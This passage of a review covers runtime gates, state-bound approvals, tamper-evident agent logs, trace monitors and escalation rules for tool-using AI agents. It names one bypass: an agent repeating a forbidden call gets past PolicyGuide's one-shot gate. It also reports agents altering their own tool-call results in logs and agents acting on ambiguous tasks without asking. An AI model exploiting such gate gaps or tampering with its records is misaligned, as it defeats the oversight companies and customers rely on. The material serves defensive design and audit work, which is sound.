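*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later system by the same three researchers, turns the policy into a workflow graph. Each point in the graph is a step, a decision or a required reply, with a condition for completing it. A verifier runs each time the customer sends a message. It starts from the saved position in the graph, moves past every step that the conversation and tool results show to be complete, and stops at the first incomplete one. The agent then receives an instruction to do that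 step.

With GPT 5.4, the share of telecom tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. PolicyGuard had raised it only to 20%. The airline and retail businesses have fewer rules about order and gained less, with airline tasks rising from 46% to 62% and retail tasks from 60% to 61%.

The agent did much better with the graph and a separate verifier than with the graph alone. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, it solved 25% of them in all four attempts with no help, 32.5% with the graph in its instructions, and 67.5% with the graph and the verifier. With a verifier that had the policy text instead of the graph, it solved 35%. Software that saves the agent's place in the procedure seems to account for much of the gain.

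Two of the researchers also listed the required telecom steps and their order. They counted a run as valid only if both the outcome and the procedure were right. Under that test, 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide were valid, compared with 17.5% with no guard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation. Its gate gives only weak protection against unauthorised changes because it intercepts the first such change after each customer message, then switches off until the customer writes again. An agent that immediately repeats the forbidden call will succeed. GPT 5.4 correctly handled 92% of the airline tasks that called for a refusal in all four attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 100% with PolicyGuard. A company could use PolicyGuide to guide the agent and still put a binding gate in front of payments.

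### Machine-checked rules

A company that relies on code gates also has to trust the software that evaluates them. A mistake in how that software handles "unless" or a missing date could let a forbidden call through even if every rule is correct. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program.

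LeanGuard's rules are of three kinds. A permit allows a type of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules the action out. LeanGuard allows a call only if

at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule produced an error.

Rules can also refer to earlier events, for instance by requiring that the agent has already read this order or that nothing has changed since the customer confirmed. The Lean proof establishes that the software's decision always matches the formal meaning of the rules, but people still have to review whether the rules match the company's policy. The rules for τ²-bench took 583 lines of code.

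This design handles customer consent differently from PolicyGuard. The customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the confirmation becomes a record that code can check. Each confirmation covers one exact action and one version of the data, and the agent can use it only once. If the order changes after the customer confirms, the confirmation no longer applies.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without LeanGuard and none with it. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a blocked agent was told only that its call had not gone through. It fell to 70.9%, not a statistically significant drop, when the agent was also told which rule the call broke and given a hint.

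Some of the policy could not be written into the rules. A language model that checked the runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of the runs that used LeanGuard with feedback, compared with 9.7% of those without LeanGuard. Both figures are approximate because the model makes mistakes.

A second test shows that very tight permissions can also block legitimate work. On DTap, a benchmark of attempts to manipulate agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had read-only permission, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. That rate did not fall in the telecom part of the benchmark, where the legitimate tasks required no changes.

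Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for permitted corrections to blocked calls. Suppose an agent tries to spend 70 units when only 40 remain in its budget. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40, along with a proof that the rules permit it. The search found a permitted correction for 88 of 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. They tested this only on recorded calls, so nobody has yet measured whether such corrections help an agent at work.

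### An approval tied to the facts behind it

Business decisions often take longer than a tool call. A manager may approve a payment on Monday that doesn't go out until Thursday. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes state-bound approvals, in which a controller records what an approval relied on and cancels the permission to act when any of it changes.

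In the main example, an insurer lets an agent approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and the agent approves one for $4,800. The controller checks the amount, the agent's authority, the required evidence, the version of the policy in force and whether the company could recover the payment. If every check passes, the controller issues an allowance, which is permission to make this one payment. It stores the allowance with every input it used, including the $4,800, the $5,000 limit and the version of the rule that set the limit.

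Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The new figure goes into a log that people and software can add to but not rewrite. Since the amount was one of the stored inputs, the controller marks the allowance as stale and makes the decision again. A claim of $7,200 requires senior review, so the payment waits. A change to the claimant's phone number would have left the allowance in place, because the decision had not used that number.

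Suppose the senior reviewer approves the higher amount. The controller records that approval, rechecks all the other requirements and issues a new allowance. Just before paying, the software that holds the login for the payment system checks with the controller whether the new allowance is still current. The design blocks new log entries between the controller's response and the instruction to pay.

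If the estimate later dropped back to $4,800, the first allowance would still be invalid. The log would show that the amount had changed twice since the agent's approval, and someone might want to know why.

An ordinary gate that compared the amount with the limit at payment time would also stop the $7,200 claim. State-bound approvals have a greater advantage when the new facts concern something the approver had to weigh. In another of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, a senior underwriter approves insurance for a commercial property after considering three departures from the company's guidelines. An inspector then reports a fourth. A gate that checks only for a senior underwriter's approval would still let the policy through, but a state-bound approval would lapse because the underwriter never considered the fourth departure.

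### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 invented cases, each a scripted series of events with no live agent. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid after the controller had first allowed the action. The state-bound controller identified all 15 and held 14 of the actions. The other required compensation because the facts changed after the controller had correctly released it but before it took effect.

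The comparison system could not have caught any of the 15, because it makes one decision and never checks again. Bhadane and colleagues chose it to isolate the effect of rechecking. They acknowledge that a gate applying current policy just before each action could catch many of the same changes, but they did not test one. Two of the four researchers give email addresses at the company RunCtrl, so they probably have a commercial interest in the design. The replay shows that the software follows its specification on cases its designers wrote, but it does not estimate how many errors a company would avoid.

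The number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43, which gives some idea of the extra work. One of the 15 cases with nothing wrong also needed a second decision because the amount had changed, though it was still within the limit.

That extra work depends on which facts count as inputs. In a further test, the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each of five cases. A version that treated every change as important made 74 new decisions and cancelled five sound approvals, while the version that tracked only the relevant inputs made no new decisions. But the researchers had listed the relevant inputs themselves, and if they had missed one, a stale approval would have remained in place.

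### When the record has moved on

An approval can go out of date even if nobody revokes it and nothing about the approver changes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, found such a case in a coding agent that runs several sessions at once. In one session, the agent asks to write to a file and waits for approval. Meanwhile, a second session gets approval for its own change to the file and saves it. When the first request goes ahead, the software confirms that the agent, file, type of action and permission are valid, but it doesn't check which version of the file it is about to replace, so the older write overwrites the newer work.

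Revocation would not have helped, since nobody had a reason to withdraw the first permission. The person who gave it had approved a change to the file as it was at the time. An agent that updates a customer record could do the same damage if the approved update contained the whole record. An address correction approved in the morning would then erase a phone number that a colleague added at noon.

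Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a database-style version check, with the file's version number stored in the approval. In a controlled test, it blocked all 160 conflicting writes. This shows that the remedy works on this kind of conflict, but the researchers observed the original failure in one live run, so their results don't show how common it is.

Version numbers can also track an agent's authority. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose limits depend on evidence that it performs well under certain market conditions. The agent queues an order under authority version 41. The market then becomes too unstable for the evidence to apply, so the system lowers the agent's limit and moves to version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software that submits orders rejects it because the version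 numbers differ, even though nobody has edited a policy or withdrawn the order's approval.

Shajari calls this number the authority epoch. It changes only when the agent's overall authority changes, so he proposes a second, optional number for conditions that affect one action, such as a required approval or the state of the record it would alter. The three kinds of version number catch different changes:

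| Number stored with the approval | It changes when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the target | Someone alters the record the agent will write to | A newer version of the file |
| Versions of the inputs | A fact or rule behind the decision changes | The claim rises to $7,200 |
| Authority epoch | The agent's overall authority changes | The trading limit falls |

The final check is quick because the software only compares epoch numbers instead of reassessing whether the market is stable enough for automated trading. But the software can't tell from the numbers what changed or whether the change matters. For example, raising the agent's trading limit would advance the epoch, so orders that had been acceptable under the lower limit would need authorisation again. Shajari tested the design only on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker.

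### Calls that miss the gate

Each of these checks protects only the actions that pass through it. An insurer could have an excellent gate on its claims tool and still lose money if the agent can also write directly to the payments database. Bhadane and colleagues would keep the payment system's login in the software that performs the final check, so the agent cannot pay without passing that check. An engineer, not the agent, would maintain the list of actions that need a check. Someone still has to find every old script, administrator's console and outside service that can make the same change.

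Agents can also violate policy without using a tool. PolicyGuard checks changes to records, so it doesn't catch an agent that promises a customer a refund without issuing one, even though the company may have to honour the promise.

Gates also fail, and their designers have made opposite choices about how to handle this. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the agent's call goes ahead, which avoids blocking legitimate work. LeanGuard blocks the call if a fact it needs is missing or unreadable. Blocking is safer for a rule about payments, but a database outage would then stop all payments.

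### Gates that are themselves out of date

A gate can rely on information as outdated as that of the agent it checks. If the adjuster has received the $7,200 estimate by email but has not entered it, the controller's record still shows $4,800 and the payment goes out. Bhadane and colleagues prove that their controller releases only actions with a current approval, but the proof assumes that every relevant change reaches the log before the action does. LeanGuard's guarantee also depends on accurate data, and Sentinel caught far fewer violations when its records were incomplete.

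An agent can also get wrong data from the software that runs its model. Zhang and colleagues studied software that serves several customers and saves time by reusing stored computations for text their requests share. When they interrupted the loading of one customer's stored data, the software still listed it as complete. In all ten runs, a second customer's agent then produced a tool call naming the first customer. The experiment recorded these calls without carrying them out. Each call was correctly formatted and came from a properly logged-in session, so a gate that checked only the format and the session would have passed it. A gate could have blocked these calls by taking the customer's identity from the login instead of the model's request.

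Outdated rules may be harder to notice. Suppose the insurer lowers the limit for unreviewed claims from $5,000 to $4,000, but nobody updates the gate. The gate will still approve the $4,800 claim and store a complete record of why it allowed the payment. A gate built from the lender's approved policy would likewise have required the extra identity check.

Converting a policy into another form creates one more copy to maintain. Reddy and colleagues' gates are code, PolicyGuard has a checklist for each tool, and PolicyGuide has a graph that a model generated once from the policy. After a policy change, a company has to rebuild each of these. PolicyGuard's verifier also receives the policy text, so if someone updates only the text, the verifier will receive both the new rule and the old checklist.

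Bhadane and colleagues' controller treats the policy version as one of the inputs to an approval, so adopting a new version cancels any pending approval that relied on the old one. It selects the version by date and type of case, and pauses the action if it can't determine which version applies. This works only after someone has entered the new version with the correct start date.

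## Logging designs and what a record must hold to reveal a stale action

When an outdated action gets past every check, the main evidence for finding it afterwards is the agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It compares logging systems on ten criteria, such as whether a log includes inputs and results, timing, and the permissions behind each action. None of the ten covers which version of a fact or rule the agent used.

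### Two records of one payment

Suppose a manager approves an invoice at 08:50 and an agent reads the vendor's record at 09:02. The purchasing department blocks the vendor at 09:40, and the agent pays at 09:45. The table shows two ways to log the payment.

| Field | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay vendor 88 $4,200 for invoice 2291 | Same |
| Time and result | 09:45, success | Same |
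| Approval | Finance manager | Finance manager, 08:50, shown vendor record version 6 |
| Vendor status the agent read | Active | Active, version 6, read at 09:02 |
| Vendor record current at payment | – | Version 7 |
| Policy applied | Payments policy | Payments policy, version 3 |
| Policy in force at payment | – | Version 3 |

The short record would be the same if nobody had blocked the vendor, so an auditor could not tell from it that anything was wrong. The full record shows that both the agent and the manager relied on version 6 when version 7 was current. The auditor still has to find out what changed between the versions, because some changes, such as a new phone number, would not have mattered. The log therefore needs the text of both versions, or a reference to a database that keeps old ones.

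More generally, let r(x) be the version of fact x that the agent relied on and c(x) the version current when it acted. Let p be the policy version it applied and q the version in force. The agent relied on something outdated if

r(x) ≠ c(x) for some x that the action depended on, or p ≠ q.

If the agent worked from a plan, r(x) has to be the version the plan was based on, not the latest version the agent read. The approval needs its own version numbers.

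The payment software can look up c(x) in the same transaction as the payment and log it. Alternatively, the log can hold only r(x) and the time of the action, and an auditor can find c(x) later in the vendor database's history. The second design requires less work during the payment but depends on accurate clocks. If the block and the payment are one second apart and the two systems' clocks differ by two seconds, the auditor can't tell which came first.

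The policy in force, q, can be harder to establish. The lender's document store still listed the old rule as approved, so a log that took both p and q from that store would have shown a match. The compliance team's own effective dates could have revealed the difference.

### Evidence beyond the tool call

To tell whether a rule had dropped out of the agent's context, an auditor needs the text the model received before it acted, or at least each summary that compaction produced. A list of tool calls doesn't include either.

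A trace also lacks facts that the agent never saw, such as the restriction on one file in the onboarding folder. Wu and Gong suggest keeping a graph like Sentinel's up to date from staff directories, document systems and access logs. An auditor would need to know what that graph contained on the day of the action, so the company would also have to keep the graph's history.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a fuller record with eight parts:

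- the tool call that the model proposed
- the policy checks on it, their results and the policy version
- any human approval, with the approver's identity, the time and the request they saw
- the command that the software actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the sources the agent read, with a hash of each, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
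- who delegated the task, and with what limits

This covers most of the payment example, but an auditor would still have to find out which vendor record was current at 09:45. On the last item, the review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check it against what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. It found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

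Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. International guidance from July 2026 instead recommends that developers log reasoning, including rejected plans. Reasoning might show that an agent noticed an old date and carried on. But a model's account of its own work can be wrong, so reasoning is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving what happened.

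### Rebuilding a decision from its case number

The lender's first logs recorded its agents' tool calls but did not link them to applicants' cases, so an auditor who started from a refused application could not reliably find the document lookups and checks that led to the refusal. The lender then required every tool call to include the case identifier, and logged every response with it. After that, internal audit could retrieve all the tool calls for any case.

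Guda and colleagues build on this with a procedure that tries to reconstruct each decision before it takes effect. Their software numbers the events in each case consecutively, then works through these steps:

1. It fetches every event with the case identifier. If there are none, or if a number is missing or an event is malformed, it returns "failed".
2. It looks for the policy that the agent used, and returns "incomplete" if there is none.
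3. It checks that the software removed personal data from everything sent to the model. If not, it returns "failed".
4. It looks for a decision, at least one tool call, and the links between them. If any are missing, it returns "incomplete".
5. It checks that the agent used only permitted tools, and that each policy was approved and in force at the time. If not, it returns "incomplete".
6. If every check passes, it returns "complete".

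Any result other than "complete" sends the case to a human reviewer. Step 5 returns "incomplete" when the log shows that the agent used an expired policy, even if no paperwork is missing.

Guda and colleagues prove that the procedure returns "complete" exactly when a case meets all their requirements for identifiers, permissions, current policy, redaction and reconstruction. The proof rests on five main assumptions:

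- Every tool call and every request to the model passes through the controlled path that logs it.
- The log contains every field that the checks use.
- The systems that report permissions, policy status and redaction are correct.
- The software that removes personal data runs inside the boundary where the company may process that data.
- Nobody can change or delete logged events.

They say the guarantee fails in practice mainly when the first assumption is broken. A script that calls a tool directly creates no event and doesn't use up a number, so the remaining events still look complete. The same happens if an event goes into another applicant's file.

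A decision can be wrong even when all five assumptions hold. If an agent misreads the date on an identity document and refuses the applicant, the log may record every step of the mistake. In the case of the lender's outdated policy, by contrast, the third assumption failed.

Adding the identifier took a lot of work because the lender's existing tools had no place for it. Engineers had to change every tool's interface, then retest and revalidate it. Guda and colleagues don't say how many hours or how much money this took, but they conclude that companies should decide on identifiers before building tools. Once the identifiers are in place, the work needed to audit a case depends on the number of events in that case, not on the size of the whole log.

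Retrofitting may take less work when all calls already pass through one point in the harness. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an agent's provider sets money aside and pays users when a trace shows a broken promise. They added its recorder to two open-source harnesses without changing individual tools. Hermes required 217 lines of adapter code and 180 lines of changes to the harness, while OpenClaw required 543 and 305. This approach records a tool's inputs and outputs, but not what the tool does in between.

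### Logs that reveal tampering

The company that holds a log may also face a complaint about it. Agents can interfere with records too. According to Hua and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research investigated a 2026 hacking incident and found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An agent should therefore not be able to write to its own log.

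Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses changes to old ones. A hash chain makes changes detectable even if someone gets around that restriction. Each record includes the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone alters record 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 6. They could recompute every later hash, but anyone who had kept a copy of one of those hashes could show that the log had changed. The final record is less secure, because no later record contains its hash.

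Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder also computes one hash for each group of 100 records and links these group hashes in a chain. It then publishes them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. This step, called anchoring, protects against a company that keeps two versions of its log, one with a manager's approval and one without, and shows them to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, but at most one matches the published hashes.

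Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with logs of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The table shows how often each design detected it.

| Design | Edited record | Deleted record | Reordered records | Two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and group hashes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, group hashes and anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

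The hash chain alone caught every edit and deletion except those at the final event, but it never detected a second version of the log. No design raised a false alarm. With every protection on, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the software signs an anchor after each group. These delays are small for an agent that takes several seconds over each tool call. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the blockchain fees at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network.

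*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that saves each run as a folder of files. The user can seal the folder with three proofs. A digital signature shows which key sealed it, a timestamp shows when, and an entry in an append-only log shows its place among other seals.

A valid signature proves only that someone had the key, so the auditor must still establish whose key it was. A timestamp proves little unless it comes from a service the auditor trusts, since anyone can set up a timestamping service and sign whatever time they like. NovaFabric therefore distinguishes intact records from those that are also trustworthy.

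NovaFabric's full recording added an average of 4.56 seconds to each run, plus about half a millisecond per recorded call. The fixed delay would more than triple the duration of a two-second job but hardly affect an hour-long one. Verifying the log of seals takes roughly 1.2 to 2 seconds per million entries, so it suits a scheduled audit better than a check before each payment.

Users can also hold evidence themselves. Hua and colleagues' software sends the user a signed hash after every record, so the provider can't later change those records unnoticed. With OpenClaw, this added 49 milliseconds, or about 1.3%, to each tool call. If a user complains and the provider doesn't produce a matching trace within three days, the user wins the dispute, which gives the provider a reason to keep its logs.

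### Unaltered logs can still be incomplete

Hashes and anchors protect a record only after the software has written it. If a payment bypasses the recorder, no record of it exists. If the software logs version 7 when the agent read version 6, the chain preserves the error. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest that secure hardware could later prove that an unmodified recorder was running, though it would not rule out every way of bypassing it.

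Designers also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. NovaFabric lets the agent continue and counts the records it drops, so an auditor at least knows that there are gaps. Guda and colleagues' design saves each event before the action goes ahead, so a logging failure would stop the action. A company could reasonably block payments when logging fails but let ordinary lookups continue.

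NovaFabric can also replay a recorded run using the saved model replies and tool results instead of live ones. Replaying the invoice payment would give the agent version 6 of the vendor record again and reproduce the payment. A matching replay would confirm what happened, but not that the vendor was still in good standing.

### Finding violations in logs

A simple query over the fields in the full payment record could list every action where r(x) differs from c(x) or p differs from q. Like a version check at a gate, the query would also flag harmless changes, but here a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time without delaying any work.

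Labelled fields make log searches more precise. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' constructed incidents, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the labelled field returned just the correct one. The researchers planted the incidents and wrote the queries themselves, so an investigator who didn't know what to look for would probably do less well.

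Hua and colleagues ran fixed rules written in code over traces from three benchmarks, first using the logs each benchmark normally produces. For two of the benchmarks, they then changed the harness to record more information as structured data, such as a customer's permission for a particular change.

| Benchmark | Violating runs | Found with ordinary logs | Found with added records | False alarms with added records |
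|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks on agents) | 427 | 93% | Not tested | 16 of 194* |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 51 |

*With ordinary logs.

Across all three benchmarks, the added records raised detection from 63.6% to 79.8% of violating runs, and false alarms from 6.7% to 7.4%. The attacks dominate these averages and are easier to detect, because the researchers could write a rule against the specific link or payment the attacker wanted. The customer-service results are a better guide to routine work. In that benchmark, the ordinary logs revealed fewer than one in five violations.

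Three language models decided by majority vote which customer-service and office runs contained violations. Their labels matched those of human reviewers in 51 of 60 sampled runs, so the detection rates are approximate. Many of the false alarms involved permissions given only in conversation. For example, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the rule flagged the email because the address was not on the approved list.

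*VIGIL* (2026) checks traces against specifications of the skills an agent uses. It found 69 of 72 violating runs and raised 8 false alarms in 80 harmless ones. A language model judging the same traces against the same policy missed 24 violations. VIGIL's misses show a limit of trace checking, because an agent can run a script whose individual steps never appear in the trace.

False alarms can overwhelm reviewers when violations are rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs broke a rule, a checker with VIGIL's error rates would find about 96 of the 100 violations and raise about 990 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven would be real. Reviewers would also get alerts about trivial breaches unless the policy distinguishes mandatory rules from advice, as *Willful Disobedience* recommends.

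Anomaly detection flags runs that differ from normal ones. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns access rules from sample runs and caught 18 of 20 policy violations. Half of the legitimate runs it rejected had unusually long inputs or processing times. Anomaly detection is poorly suited to catching agents that follow outdated rules. At the lender, extra identity checks were normal before the policy changed, so an agent that kept requesting them would look normal afterwards, while one that followed the new rule would stand out. Naagarajan and Streif point out that skipped steps are also hard to detect, because an omission barely changes the overall pattern of a run.

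General-purpose models have not reliably reviewed traces either. Naagarajan and Streif cite Advani's tests on τ²-bench runs that falsely reported success. No combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good runs from bad. *TrajAD* (2026) also found that general-purpose models struggled to recognise faulty runs, and that its own detector did better. TrajAD checks each step after the agent has taken it, so it can stop the next step but cannot prevent a faulty payment.

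Hua and colleagues' verifier checked a trace of 10,000 records in about 0.3 seconds, after the provider took 0.4 seconds to sign and send it. But their process starts only when a user complains, and an applicant who doesn't know that a rule has changed has no reason to complain. Slow processing is therefore not the main cause of the weeks-long delays in *When Errors Become Narratives*. A company that wants to find stale actions sooner has to run the query routinely.

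### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. Article 26(6) requires companies that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Guda and colleagues note that the duties for uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, apply from 2 December 2027. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026. An agent that changes flight bookings would probably not count as high-risk, so many companies will have to set their own logging standards.

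Article 12 does not require hash chains or blockchains, nor does it require a lender to log the policy version that was current when its agent acted. A company could therefore keep automatic logs for the required period and still be unable to show that a decision was stale. The six-month legal minimum may also be too short. One of Anthropic's test incidents went unnoticed for six to eight months, and a company that deleted its logs after six might have had nothing left to examine.

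In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. In May 2025, the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how this rule applies to AI, but the rule remains. When several agents contribute to a refusal, the log has to show which documents and checks led to it. Accurate reasons don't guarantee a correct decision, because a notice can describe exactly what an agent considered even when the agent applied a policy that the lender has dropped.

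The international guidance from July 2026, which is not legally binding, also divides up responsibility for logging. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls and results, and let users inspect what an agent did for them. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping a coherent audit trail.

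### The privacy cost of full logs

A complete trace can contain everything a customer typed and every record the agent opened. NovaFabric stores model prompts and replies by default when it records Python programs, and choosing a lower recording level does not yet prevent this. Its pattern-based scan for secrets misses many passwords, access tokens and kinds of personal data. Seyedkazemi Ardebili advises users to treat NovaFabric as a system that stores prompts.

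Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the content of each event separately. A company can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole group, the recipient can open every event in that group. Hashes also offer limited privacy, because someone who has only the hash of a phone number could try every possible number until one matched.

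Deleting data can conflict with keeping evidence. In Agent Flight Recorder, a company that wants to delete one event has to destroy or replace the key for the event's whole group, because the software can use the group's key to recompute the event's own key after it is destroyed. The company has to do this without losing access to the other events it still needs. In NovaFabric, a legal hold, which preserves records for a possible dispute, currently blocks all requests to erase personal data from the same registry, including those from people unconnected to the dispute.

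The version numbers that reveal stale facts are much less sensitive than full traces. In the payment example, "vendor 88, version 6" is enough to show a mismatch without copying the vendor's bank details into the log, as long as the vendor database still has version 6. Investigating a lost rule is harder, because the auditor needs to see the text that the model received. Where the law allows, a company could keep version numbers and approvals for years and delete the prompts much sooner, but it could not investigate a lost rule discovered after the prompts were deleted.

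## Escalation designs and when an agent should stop and ask

A log can show that a payment was based on outdated information, but only after the money has gone. While the payment is still pending, the agent or the software around it can respond to doubt in several ways, including asking a person.

### Seven responses to doubt

Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller that can respond to an action in six ways before it happens. They treat undoing an action as a separate recovery step.

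| Response | What happens | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The action goes ahead | The facts, rule and authority are all current |
| Proceed under observation | The action goes ahead and the company monitors the result | Some doubt remains, but the company could reverse the effect |
| Request evidence | The action stops until a named fact or document arrives | The record lacks something that policy requires |
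| Wait | The action stops until a condition clears | Nobody has settled which version of a rule applies |
| Escalate | The action stops and a person with authority decides | The agent or an earlier approver lacked authority, or doubt remains about an irreversible action |
| Refuse | The action does not happen | Policy forbids it, whoever approves |
| Undo | The company reverses the effect or compensates for it | The action has taken effect and was wrong |

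Escalation can fix a lack of authority, but it can't make a forbidden action acceptable. A senior underwriter can approve a large insurance policy that a junior one cannot. If nobody at the insurer may sell a certain type of policy, sending one to a reviewer wastes time and risks a mistaken approval.

Undoing an agent's actions also has limits. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes restoring a database from compensating for something that has happened outside it. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but to correct a wrong refund it has to get the money back from the customer.

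### When a question is worth its cost

In Bhadane and colleagues' design, forbidden actions are refused and actions without the required authority are escalated, whether or not the company could reverse them. Reversibility matters only if doubt remains after these checks. The agent may then take a reversible action under observation, but an irreversible one goes to a person.

A simple rule for the remaining doubt compares the expected loss with the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss left after any attempt to undo it, and k the cost of asking, including the delay. The agent should ask if

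p × L > k.

p rises as the agent's information gets older. If a fraction s of changes to the record would change the right action, staleness alone makes p about s(1 − e^(−λg)), where λ is the rate at which the record changes and g is the time since the agent read it.

For example, if an agent read an order ten minutes ago, orders change once a day on average, and half of the changes affect refunds, the chance that a refund is now wrong is about 0.35%. The chance is about 4.8% for a contract that the legal department reviewed nine days ago, if its terms change every 90 days on average and half of the changes matter. For a deletion, the example assumes a 1% chance that one of the listed records has become evidence in a legal case since someone drew up the list. These figures are invented, as are the losses and costs below.

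| Action | Chance of error | Loss after undoing | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 | 0.35% | $80 | $0.28 | $5 | Proceed |
| Sign the contract | 4.8% | $20,000 | About $950 | $100 | Escalate |
| Delete records permanently | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $100 | Escalate |
| Move records to a 30-day recycle bin | 1% | $200 | $2 | $100 | Proceed under observation |

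In all four cases, the agent should reread the record before asking a person, because rereading takes far less time and effort. It removes most of the doubt caused by the record's age and leaves the questions only a person can settle. The two deletions also show that a company can reduce the number of questions by making actions easier to reverse.

The probability p is hard to estimate because few companies know how often their records change or how often a change matters. Rough estimates are still enough to treat an $80 refund differently from a permanent deletion. The rule also doesn't override policy, so an agent with no authority to sign contracts has to escalate even when the expected loss is tiny.

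### Test cases for denying, holding and escalating

Wang and colleagues turn some of these distinctions into fixtures, which are test cases with a fixed input and a required answer. In their method, every check on a proposed action returns pass, fail or unknown. The software denies the action if any check fails. If none fails but an unknown needs a new decision from someone with authority, it escalates. If the only unknowns are ones that time may resolve, it holds the action. It allows the action only if every check passes.

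| Situation | Required answer | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has revoked the permission behind the action | Deny | Send nothing, reserve no money or stock, and keep a record of the denial |
| Required evidence is missing but may still arrive | Hold | Record what would end the hold, a deadline and what happens at the deadline |
| The current permission is insufficient, but someone can grant a new one | Escalate | Block the original action and record who must decide and why |

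The order of priority matters when a case has more than one problem. Suppose an agent is holding a payment because a receipt is missing. The account owner revokes the agent's permission, and an hour later the receipt arrives. Software that was waiting only for the receipt would now make the payment. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, the receipt's arrival causes every check to be rerun, and the payment is denied because the permission was revoked.

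If a reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline, for example because they are on holiday, the request can be denied, escalated or left unresolved, but the agent can't treat the silence as permission to act.

Wang and colleagues have released a small program that gives the required answers on these fixtures. It doesn't run an agent or carry out actions, so it tests the decision rules but not whether a deployed system would follow them. They also propose measuring the share of cases in which an agent escalates when nothing requires it to. Without this measure, an agent that sent every decision to a person would look perfectly safe.

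### Do agents ask when they should?

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. In one ambiguous task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask a short question instead of guessing, but they sent or changed something before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

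Agents acted too soon in 10.6% of runs where the possible targets stood alone, and in 76.1% of runs where the target belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring series. The second figure comes from only eight tasks, but company records are often connected in this way. The test also counts a lucky guess as a violation, since the agent did not know which email the user meant.

Newer models also ask users few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases.

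Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, though some of these may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, and 23% concerned no requirement. On tasks that involved an action, agents did not ask in 22% of cases where the user wanted to review it first, and asked in 16% of cases where the user had told them to go ahead.

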